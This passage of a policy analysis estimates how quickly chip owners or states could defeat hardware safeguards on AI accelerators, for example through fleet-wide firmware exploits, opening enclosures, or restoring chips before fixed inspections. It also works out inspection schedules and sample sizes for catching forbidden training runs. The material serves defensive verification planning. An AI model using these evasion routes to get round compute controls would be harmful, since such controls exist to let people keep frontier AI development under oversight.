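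A slow team would also free fewer chips and train for longer. Ten teams that each take two hours per chip can free 100 chips a day. They would reach 10^26 FLOP soonest by freeing about 17,000 chips, according to the formula for the fastest combination of tampering and training. The whole process would take 346 days, including downtime, so quarterly inspections would give several chances to catch them. But the same teams could reach 10^24 FLOP with only 1,700 chips in about 40 days, which is short enough to fit between two quarterly inspections.

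### Weaknesses that every chip shares

Chips of the same model usually run the same firmware, so a weakness in one is a weakness in all of them. An owner who can exploit it may be able to change the whole fleet over the data centre's network, much as an administrator installs an update. Disabling the safeguard on 100,000 chips would then take hours or days, little longer than on 1,000. A physical barrier, however, has to be defeated on each device separately, so twice as many chips take twice as much work.

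An owner who has several ways to defeat a safeguard will choose the fastest. A strong enclosure therefore adds nothing to F if the owner can defeat the safeguard without opening the enclosure. Planners should count the hours needed to get through the enclosure only if they have good reason to think the firmware inside is sound.

Manufacturers can repair firmware remotely, but not a weak enclosure. CNAS proposes a security module on each chip that would force owners to install the repaired version. This works for flaws that defenders know about, but an owner who has found a new one can keep it secret until the fleet is ready to train.

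O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving chips different designs, so that an attack on one design affects only part of the fleet. If an owner of 100,000 H100s could bypass the safeguard on only a quarter of them at once, the window for 10^26 FLOP would lengthen from 29 days to 116.

### Protections proposed for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the FlexHEG design, in which a sealed enclosure surrounds each AI chip, its memory and the processor that checks the rules. One enclosure could instead hold several chips, and Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries as large as a server tray, a rack or an entire data centre.

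Larger enclosures are quicker to design, because engineers don't have to fit them closely around a particular chip, but they leave the owner fewer enclosures to open. If each enclosure in the example held eight chips, the owner would have to open 6,000 enclosures instead of 48,000. At two hours each, opening them would take three days instead of 24, and fleet tampering time would fall from 30 days to nine. Each enclosure would have to take eight times as long to open to bring fleet tampering time back to 30 days.

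Designers can detect interference by running a fine mesh of conductors through the enclosure's walls and continuously measuring its electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). Damage to the mesh changes the reading. Other designs send radio waves through the enclosure and check for changes in the reflections. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, so that no single failure disables the protection, and a battery to keep them running when the power is off.

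The enclosure can also supply a secret key. Manufacturing variations give each enclosure slightly different electrical properties, which a circuit can measure and turn into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer recover the key it needs to read its data or sign its reports. This works without a battery. But producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure would still need active sensors while the chip is running. If the key unlocks the same secret on every chip, a single leak could also weaken the protection of the whole fleet.

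In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building the protection into the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would keep a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block disables its operation. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

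A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 a tight limit once designers add defences against more sophisticated attacks. This seems manageable, since blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip. Whether the blocks would withstand real attacks is a harder question. Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret $1 billion project by a non-state group from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. For 10,000 chips, that is a budget of $100,000 per chip. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case.

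Manufacturers can't add security blocks to chips they have already made. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with built-in protection would displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started now, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. An agreement that begins before then would have to rely mostly on enclosures and other equipment that engineers can add to existing chips.

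### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Much of the existing tamper protection was developed for smart cards and other small devices that produce little heat. An Nvidia B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, and a rack of 72 can give off more than 86 kilowatts. That heat has to leave through the same boundary that is supposed to keep attackers out.

A protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through its walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that blocks direct lines of sight, and using radio sensors to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Both ideas add parts that can fail or leak.

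Repairs also complicate inspection. During 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. At the same rate per chip, 48,000 chips would have about 26 interruptions a day. Many would not require anyone to open an enclosure, but requiring an inspector at every repair could still keep inspectors constantly busy. If technicians could open enclosures without an inspector, inspectors would have to work out which broken seals came from real repairs.

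Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody opens once they are sealed. A rack could contain spare chips so that it keeps working after a few failures. This works better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where each chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could interfere with training on a large cluster. If each chip's sensors gave one false alarm every ten years, a fleet of 48,000 chips would have about 13 a day. If each false alarm destroyed the chip, the fleet would lose almost 5,000 chips a year. Operators would want less sensitive sensors, which might let an attacker do more without triggering an alarm.

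### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. It was hiring engineers to design and prototype tamper-detection elements such as sensor layers, according to a job notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's work as an example of enclosures for accelerators.

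Independent attacks on working equipment would help planners more than further designs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. A government-funded research institute will attack the system, including by physical tampering, and choose its tests without showing them to Lucid in advance. Both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

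The project aims to finish this work within 18 months. If the attackers record how long each successful attack takes, and how long it takes to repeat it on the second server, planners will have a rough value for h. But the testbed has only 16 chips, and Lucid says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It also cites an assessment by the hardware engineering firm Amodo that grades progress on physical security and audits as "not on track".

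Other projects focus on monitoring the data centre from outside the chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that records network traffic and repeats some of the computations to check what the chips did. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Their design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor, but it assumes that someone guards the building against hidden connections.

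*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes making the whole data centre the security boundary, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can check. The cameras mainly shorten the detection delay and do little to slow work on the chips, but they make it risky to bring in hundreds of technicians. This could force the owner to use fewer teams, which would lengthen F. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also treats guards, access controls and inspection as prerequisites, and does not rely on seals or PUFs alone to prevent tampering.

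### What security ratings measure

A certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for devices that protect encryption keys, doesn't give a value for h, because the standard's four levels specify protective features and tests rather than a number of hours. Level 2 requires the device to show evidence of tampering. Level 3 adds a response when someone opens a cover or door, and level 4 requires the device to detect intrusion from any direction and erase its secrets.

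Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that IBM and a company called Private Machines between them sold four devices with a level 4 rating. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This is encouraging evidence that the devices resist ordinary attackers, but weak evidence that they resist states, which would not normally publish their successes. The devices are also cryptographic processors, and O'Gara and colleagues think AI hardware would need requirements beyond those of levels 3 and 4.

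Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying security products, evaluators score the difficulty of an attack by how long it takes and by the expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product it requires. The general method sorts time into bands, from up to a day to more than six months. But the scores are added together, so a product can earn a high rating even if an attack is quick, because the attack requires rare experts and expensive equipment. States have both, so they may need far less time than the overall rating suggests.

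For smart cards, evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. This is close to the distinction between preparation time and hours per chip, and a similar scheme for AI accelerators would be very useful. It would need narrower time bands than the smart-card scheme, whose bands include "less than one hour" and "less than one day". An attack in the second band could take the 200 teams in the example anywhere from 12 days (at one hour per chip) to 288 days (at 24 hours per chip) to repeat across the fleet.

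In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 types of security seal and defeated all of them with quick, cheap methods, often within minutes. At five minutes per seal, 200 teams could defeat 48,000 seals in a day, so a seal by itself should add almost nothing to F.

These results don't show that a state could secretly defeat every seal in a guarded data centre, because the tests covered existing types of seal, usually one at a time, and a new design could be much better. Petrie and Aarne accept that some older seals are breakable, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. This seems plausible if the data centre also has cameras and guards.

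### Companies, non-state groups and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides attackers into three groups by what they can realistically do. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack some chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. States have specialised laboratories that could defeat individual chips, but the paper calls it "economically implausible" for them to do this to thousands. According to the paper, the greater danger is that a state secretly weakens chips during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

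The number of people an attacker can use also depends on whether the attacker is willing to be caught. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a small number of trusted employees, because any of them might inform the authorities. They note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in its cheating on emissions tests. A state acting secretly might use hundreds of specialists, and one that has openly broken an agreement might use thousands.

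If each chip takes two hours, the ten-team column in the earlier table is a reasonable starting point for a company, and gives 486 days to free 48,000 chips. A state using 600 people in secret would need 54 days, and one using 6,000 openly would need 11. A company might finish faster than 486 days if it found a firmware flaw, the kind of attack it is most likely to try, so the long times in the first column apply only if the firmware is secure.

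The claim that physical attacks don't scale is persuasive for delicate laboratory work on chips, but less so for enclosures and circuit boards, where the work might be much simpler. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those workers weren't defeating strong security, but the reports suggest that people can physically modify AI hardware on an industrial scale when they have a reason to. Cost may not deter a state that expects the forbidden model to give it a decisive military advantage.

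A weakness inserted during manufacture would leave inspectors with the least time. The state would already know about the weakness when the chips arrived, so it would need almost no preparation and might be able to exploit every chip at once. Petrie and Aarne point out that states subject to an agreement may insist on helping to design or make the safeguards, which would give them an opportunity to insert one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They add that nobody can repair such weaknesses once the chips are in use.

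For a fleet that a state controls, planners should therefore set F to zero unless independent experts have checked both the firmware and a sample of the manufactured chips. Even if those checks have been done, planners should use the shortest time per chip that testers have achieved and assume the state can supply thousands of workers. At two hours per chip, the estimate for 48,000 chips is 11 days, including six days of downtime that a well-organised state might largely avoid.

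## Choosing the interval and the number of chips to inspect

In the running example, inspectors have to find the tampering within W = 60 days of its start, which leaves 30 days to confirm it and stop the run. Planners have to decide when inspectors visit and how many chips they check. Inspectors will miss the 60-day limit if they come too late or if they check only untouched chips before then.

### Fixed dates and random dates

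Suppose for now that any visit after tampering starts will uncover it. An owner who knows the dates of fixed visits will start tampering just after one, so the next visit will come in time if the interval is shorter than W and too late if it is longer.

Inspectors could instead draw lots every morning, with a 1 in I chance of visiting that day. They would then visit once every I days on average, and the chance that they make no visit within W days is

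e^(−W/I)

The owner gains nothing by starting just after a visit, because another visit is as likely the next day as on any other day. The table shows the chance that inspectors come in time if the owner picks the starting date that is best for them.

| Average interval | Visits a year | Fixed dates, W = 60 days | Random dates, W = 60 days | Fixed dates, W = 30 days | Random dates, W = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
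| 20 days | 18 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 78% |
| 45 days | 8 | 100% | 74% | 0% | 49% |
| 90 days | 4 | 0% | 49% | 0% | 28% |
| 180 days | 2 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 15% |

Fixed dates are better if inspectors can visit often. With W at 60 days, fixed visits just under 60 days apart always come in time, while random visits need to average one every 20 days for a 95% chance of doing so. Random dates are better if the budget allows only a few visits. At four visits a year, random visits come in time in about half of cases, while fixed visits never do.

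The last two columns matter because W is only an estimate, and it falls to 30 days if the owner needs half as much compute as planners assumed. A fixed 45-day schedule that was certain to succeed would then be certain to fail, while random visits at the same rate would still have a 49% chance of success. Planners should therefore rely on fixed dates only if the interval is shorter than W under pessimistic assumptions. If tampering takes 30 days but training takes only three, W is three days. A fixed schedule would then need about 120 visits a year, and random monthly visits would have only about a 10% chance of coming in time.

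Making one visit on a random day in every 45-day period can be worse than either a fixed schedule or fully random visits. If inspectors happen to come on the first day of a period, the owner knows that nobody will return for the next 44 days. The chance of another visit within 60 days is then only 36%, and the owner can wait for such an opportunity. Adding random visits to a fixed schedule is safer, as long as inspectors never cancel one kind of visit because the other has just happened. The fixed visits also limit the longest gap. With random visits alone, averaging one every 45 days, there would be a 2% chance of no visit for 180 days.

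Random dates work best if inspectors give little notice, since an owner might use a longer warning to restore some chips. Baker reports that countries that accept the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, have to admit inspectors at two hours' notice or less, compared with 24 hours before. For exported AI chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests scheduled or unannounced visits, depending on the risk and the company's record. Under this proposal, the company would send its inventory and the names of its guides before each visit. For an unannounced visit, inspectors would need this information on file already.

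### How many chips to check

If an owner has tampered with a share q of the chips, a randomly chosen chip is untouched with probability 1 − q. The chance that n checks all miss the tampering is (1 − q)^n, so the number of checks needed to find at least one tampered chip with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

| Share tampered with | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
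| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips tampered with, not on the size of the fleet. If a tenth are tampered with, 22 checks give a 90% chance of finding one, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million. But a violator needs a fixed number of chips to reach a given amount of compute in a given time, so in a larger fleet the tampered share is smaller and inspectors need more checks. In a fleet of a million H100s, the 48,000 needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 60 days are 4.8%, and inspectors need 47 checks for a 90% chance of finding one. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only about 480 chips, and inspectors need about 4,800 checks.

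If visits are frequent, inspectors can also arrive when the owner has tampered with fewer chips. Suppose they visit the fleet of a million chips every week, and the owner takes 30 days to tamper with 48,000. At the first visit, only about 11,200 chips show marks, so inspectors must check 205 chips instead of 47. They can take a smaller sample if the schedule leaves time for more visits before the limit.

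The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose at random from a complete list of chips. If the owner tampers with whole servers of eight chips, checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one, so inspectors should spread their checks across servers. They must also confirm that each chip is the one on the list. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and examining the labels for tampering. A stronger but slower method is to screen chips by serial number first and then verify a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically.

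### Inspectors who miss some tampering

An inspector may examine a tampered chip and miss the tampering. If inspectors recognise tampering with probability d, each check finds it with probability q × d, so q × d replaces q in the formula.

| Share tampered with | Inspectors always notice | They notice half the time | They notice a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 checks | 45 | 114 |
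| 1% | 230 checks | 460 | 1,151 |

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of finding tampering. It shows that a larger sample can make up for inspectors' poor eyesight or hurried work, as long as each miss is independent of the others. But if the owner can open the enclosure without leaving any mark the inspectors would recognise, they will miss the tampering on every chip. If planners think there is a 20% chance that such a method exists, they can't claim more than an 80% chance of detection, however many chips they check. Sending a few chips to a laboratory for a different kind of examination would be more useful than enlarging the sample.

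Repeated visits raise the odds in the same way as a larger sample. If each visit has a 54% chance of finding the tampering, three visits have a 90% chance between them, but all three must come before the limit. For random visits, planners can combine timing and sampling in one formula. If a visit finds the tampering with probability p, the chance that no visit finds it within W days is

e^(−p × W / I)

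If W is 60 days and inspectors sample enough chips to have a 90% chance of finding tampering on each visit, randomly timed visits averaging 45 days apart give them a 70% chance of finding it in time. Visits on fixed dates 45 days apart raise that chance to 90%. How high the chance needs to be depends partly on what the owner stands to lose if caught.

### Shavit's formula

In 2023, Shavit proposed a design that combines several of these factors and also checks what chips have computed. At random moments, each chip's firmware would copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory, save the copy and record a digital fingerprint of it. The owner would have to produce training records that match each fingerprint. Inspectors would check the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and look for physical tampering with the logging system.

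With M for the number of chips the owner has, the number that inspectors must check in each round is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − v) × T_m / T

where v = H / (a × T × M) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

| Term | Meaning | Value in Shavit's calculations |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of finding the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | varies |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64×10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
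| T | Length of the run | the published figures match one year |
| M | Chips the owner has | 1,000 to 10 million |
| f | Fingerprints per chip per day | 0.1, or one every ten days |
| T_m | Time between rounds of checks | 30 days |

H / (a × T) is the number of chips needed to finish the run in time T, and dividing it by M gives their share of the fleet. The term in brackets is the chance that a chip has recorded at least one fingerprint since the last round, which is 95% with these values. This chance has the same effect as d, the chance that an inspector notices tampering. Multiplying by T_m / T spreads the checks over all the rounds during the run.

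An owner with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP in a year using 314 of them, since the run takes about 115,000 chip-days (one chip working for one day). Those 314 chips are 0.31% of the fleet, or 0.30% after allowing for chips without a fingerprint. Finding at least one of them takes 771 checks, or about 64 a month. Shavit gives figures for other runs and fleets.

| Run to be caught | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
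|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14×10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 checks a year | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56×10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9×10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27×10^26 FLOP | fleet too small | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3×10^28 FLOP | fleet too small | fleet too small | 58 |

When the tampered share is small, the formula reduces to roughly

checks per year = 884 × M × a / H

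The length of a training run barely affects the chance of detecting it, because an owner who uses fewer chips for longer is harder to find in each round of inspections but has to go undetected through more rounds. Shavit calculates that training for up to 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the work over more chips doesn't help the owner either, because there are more chips to find. But both results concern whether inspectors ever find the run, not how soon, and an owner who can finish in three days may not mind if they find it on day 30.

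Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed, which is cautious because real violators would need more chips or more time. Assuming that inspectors have a complete list of chips is optimistic, since many chips have no known owner. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to one run, so inspectors who visit only one owner would see a tiny share of the chips involved. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one fleet, which requires many more checks.

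The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H. Fingerprints from the first H FLOP don't prove a violation, since the owner could legally have stopped training there, and a run that barely passes H is very unlikely to leave a fingerprint from after that point. Shavit suggests halving H if this gap matters, and argues that a violation smaller than twofold may have limited consequences. A broken safeguard is a violation however little training the owner has done, so inspectors looking for broken seals don't face this problem and can set the bracketed term in the formula to the chance that they notice one.

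### The number of inspectors worldwide

For a worldwide scheme, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is easier if the chips are brought to a central place, the scheme would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

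The simplified formula depends only on the fleet's total computing power if inspectors choose each chip with probability proportional to its speed, so planners can use estimates in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and projected that the total would roughly triple in 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, including some under construction, had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July. This was about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a deployed total of about 44 million.

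| Run to be caught | 20 million (end of 2025) | 44 million (July 2026) | 60 million (end of 2026, if the stock triples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 checks a year | 34,000 | 46,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 153,000 | 340,000 | 460,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 3.4 million | 4.6 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 15 million | 34 million | 46 million |

If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, finding a run of 10^25 FLOP in the July stock would take about 340 inspectors. This is more than Shavit estimated but about the size of the IAEA's inspectorate. MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP would need 3,400 inspectors, and its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would need 34,000. The lower limit would require three checks a year for every four H100-equivalents in the world. All these figures would double if violators trained with 8-bit numbers, because Shavit's value for a is the H100's 16-bit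 speed.

The inspection work would be divided very unevenly between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If the July stock were divided the same way, finding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 245 inspectors in the United States and 34 in China. An agreement that allowed each country the same number of inspectors on the other's territory would therefore give Chinese inspectors much weaker coverage than US inspectors.

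The totals will soon be out of date. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales of AI computing power have been rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the number of checks needed to find a run that produces the same capability would grow 15-fold each year. A staff of 340 would have to grow to about 5,000 in the first year.

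### Catching a run before it ends

Shavit's formula gives the number of checks needed to find a run within T_m days of its end, with T_m set to 30 in these calculations. Detection that late could deter a company that fears prosecution, but it doesn't satisfy the timing condition, because the owner already has the weights. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests aiming for a fraction of H and checking chips continuously instead of in monthly rounds.

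Suppose that a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 60 days, and that confirming a finding and stopping the run together take 30 days. If we ignore the time spent tampering, inspectors have to find the run by its halfway point, at 5×10^24 FLOP. Shavit's fingerprints guarantee detection only at twice the target, so inspectors would have to set the target at a quarter of H. For the fleet of 100,000 H100s, the number of checks would rise from about 770 a year to about 3,080, or eight or nine a day. Broken seals count as evidence from the start, so inspectors who look for broken seals could set the target at half of H and make about 1,540 checks a year, or four a day.

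For broken seals, the number of checks increases by a factor of

B / (B − C − R)

where B is the length of the run, C is the time to confirm a finding and R is the response lag. The table applies this to different runs.

| Length of run | Confirming and stopping take 30 days | 5 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.5 times as many checks | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 60 days | 2 times | 1.09 | 1.02 |
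| 29 days | too late | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 10 days | too late | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 days | too late | too late | 1.5 |

Checking continuously requires inspecting surprisingly few chips, because a fast run uses many chips at once and a random check is likely to hit one. Even a three-day run would require only about 50% more checks, if inspectors could confirm a finding and stop the run within a day. If confirming and stopping take longer than the run itself, extra checks can't make up for the delay. Inspectors would also need the time that tampering takes, and would have to find the tampering before training starts.

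How the checks are spread over the year matters more than their total. An inspectorate that makes 771 checks a year could do about 193 each quarter. This would give a 90% chance of finding tampering if 1.2% of the fleet had been tampered with, but only on four days of the year. Two checks every day would use about the same number of chips and leave the owner no day without an inspection. The added cost is mainly for travel, or for staff who live near the site.

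Inspectors wouldn't need to travel if owners sent in the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. They designed this to show that chips are still in the right country, but inspectors could also check the chips for tampering, as long as the owner can't undo it in the time allowed. Shipping would be less practical for a sealed enclosure that holds a whole rack.

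Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000. Shavit's 771 checks would add more than that, and the 1,540 checks needed to find a 60-day run halfway through would add more than three times the 450. This still seems tolerable, particularly if inspectors lend the owner spare chips, as Avellar and Grunewald also suggest.

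### Random audits or permanent inspectors

Later proposals give more detail on what inspectors should do than on how often. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to show whether owners are diverting chips, because a frontier training run needs so many. The arithmetic supports this for large runs. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could cover a fleet of 100,000 H100s with fewer than 80 checks a year. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, they would need about 76,000, so the argument fails for the low thresholds that would apply to further training of an existing model.

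Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too expensive to be routine and would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. For regular monitoring, they would rely on remote location checks and video. This is reasonable for finding smuggled chips, but a location check doesn't show whether someone has opened a chip's enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require developers to submit training runs on monitored clusters to inspectors, including all the code. That would mean regular work for inspectors at every large site. However, an owner who had tampered with the chips would presumably not submit the forbidden run.

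If W is only a few days, the practical choice is to station inspectors at the site. There are precedents in arms control. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, and this continued until 2001. The 2015 Iran deal included daily inspections at some facilities, according to Baker.

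Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. Staffing 60 very large data centres this way would take about 300 people, slightly more than the IAEA's inspectorate in 2021. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, the five at one site could check 5,000 chips. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need about 850 checks a year to find a run of 10^26 FLOP and 8,500 to find one of 10^25. Five inspectors could therefore easily cover a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but 10^25 would take nine and 10^24 would take 85.

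Resident inspectors could also notice signs that checking a sample of chips would miss, such as hundreds of technicians arriving with tools, so they could find physical tampering well before it reached most of the chips. But owners may object to having inspectors near their models and data, and Shavit expects security-conscious owners to prefer sending chips to a neutral site.

The 60 sites also hold only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so inspectors would still have to make random visits to other sites. Stationing people at the largest sites first makes sense because those have the shortest breakout windows. Inspectors should draw their samples from all the chips one owner controls, because the owner could tamper with a few chips at each site and connect them.

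Permanent inspectors can cut the detection delay to a day or two, but they don't shorten the response time. If it still takes 30 days to confirm a finding and stop a training run, an owner who can tamper through the firmware in hours and train for three days will finish four weeks before anyone can stop the run.

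## Making sure the evidence survives until the inspector arrives

Every calculation so far has assumed that a tampered chip still shows signs of tampering when inspectors check it. If the owner reverses the tampering before the visit, inspectors will find nothing, even if they arrive on time and check enough chips. Whether the owner can do this depends mainly on how long the chips take to restore and how much warning the owner gets.

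### Notice and restoration time

An owner who knows when inspectors will come can alter the chips after one visit and restore them before the next. Suppose altering a fleet takes a day, restoring it takes another, and inspectors come every 14 days. The owner can then train for 12 days between visits, saving the weights before restoring the chips, and finish a 60-day run in 70 days. Weekly visits would stretch the run to 84 days and visits every three days to 180, but inspectors would never see an altered chip. Fixed visits would block the run only if they left no time for training, which in this case means a visit every two days.

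Random visits without notice work better. By the same reasoning as in the previous section, if inspectors make λ visits a day on average and the chips stay altered for τ days, the chance that at least one visit falls in that time is

1 − e^(−λτ)

With one visit a month on average (λ = 1/30) and chips that stay altered for 30 days, the chance that an inspector arrives while the chips are still altered is 63%. If inspectors give a week's notice and the owner can restore the fleet in five days, that chance drops to zero, because the owner can finish two days before the visit.

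If the notice, n days, is shorter than the restoration time, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−λ(τ − n)). The owner gains only n days, because they can postpone the tampering if they have already received notice of a visit. The table uses the same monthly visits and 30 days of alteration.

| Notice | Restoring takes 5 days | 12 hours | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 63% | 0% |
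| 24 hours | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 week | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving an owner advance notice of an inspection destroys little evidence if the notice is shorter than the time needed to restore the altered chips, but longer notice lets the owner remove all of it. In practice the loss is more gradual, because an owner who has to restore chips one by one will have finished some of them when inspectors arrive. With 24 hours' notice and a five-day restoration, a fifth of the altered chips would look untouched, and inspectors would need about a quarter more checks.

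Inspectors should also keep their choice of chips secret until they are in the room. If they send the serial numbers in advance, the owner has to restore only those chips, which might take hours even if restoring the whole fleet would take weeks. The return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose have this weakness, so they reliably detect tampering only if it leaves a permanent mark.

Data centre owners may object that they need time to secure confidential information before inspectors enter. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar objection at enrichment plants, where the design of the centrifuge halls is sensitive. According to the IAEA, at plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, its inspectors can enter those halls at short notice under a procedure that protects the technical details. At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA combines random visits at short notice with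 "mailbox declarations", in which the operator reports production data in near real time.

A data centre could do the same by filing a daily record of every enclosure technicians opened and why. The owner would have to file it before knowing whether an inspector was coming, and so couldn't later invent a repair to explain a broken seal.

Even an unannounced visit gives some warning, since inspectors have to pass the gate and walk to the racks. An owner who can reverse a firmware change over the network in a few minutes may be able to do so before they reach the chips. In that case, inspectors need evidence that the owner can't remove.

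### Evidence that the owner can't undo

Shavit expects most attacks on a chip's hardware to cause damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This is a good reason to expect physical work on the chip itself to leave lasting evidence. It is less reassuring about seals, since Johnston's team defeated so many of them, and it doesn't cover firmware changes that leave the chip physically intact.

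A seal gives permanent evidence that it was opened if nobody can close it again or replace it with a copy. The IAEA uses single-use passive seals, with a unique number and unique markings on the body. It also uses reusable active seals, with a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing. Active seals would suit a data centre with frequent repairs, because inspectors could compare the logged times with the repair records. With either type, inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, since an intact seal doesn't show that the container is intact.

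An enclosure that loses its secret key when someone opens it gives stronger evidence, because the chip can then no longer sign its reports. A replacement enclosure would produce a different key, so inspectors need a trusted list of the public keys that match the original secret keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the chips' manufacture publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. The evidence fails if someone obtains the secret key without damaging the enclosure. To guard against this, they propose a layout in which nobody can reach the circuits that handle the key without first destroying the key.

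Another advantage of signed reports over seals is that inspectors can check them for every chip. Suppose an owner restores 48,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 but leaves a visible mark on one in a thousand of them. Inspectors examining chips at random would need to check about 4,800 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 48 marks. If the same 48 chips had lost their keys and every chip had to sign a report each day, all 48 would be missing from the next day's reports.

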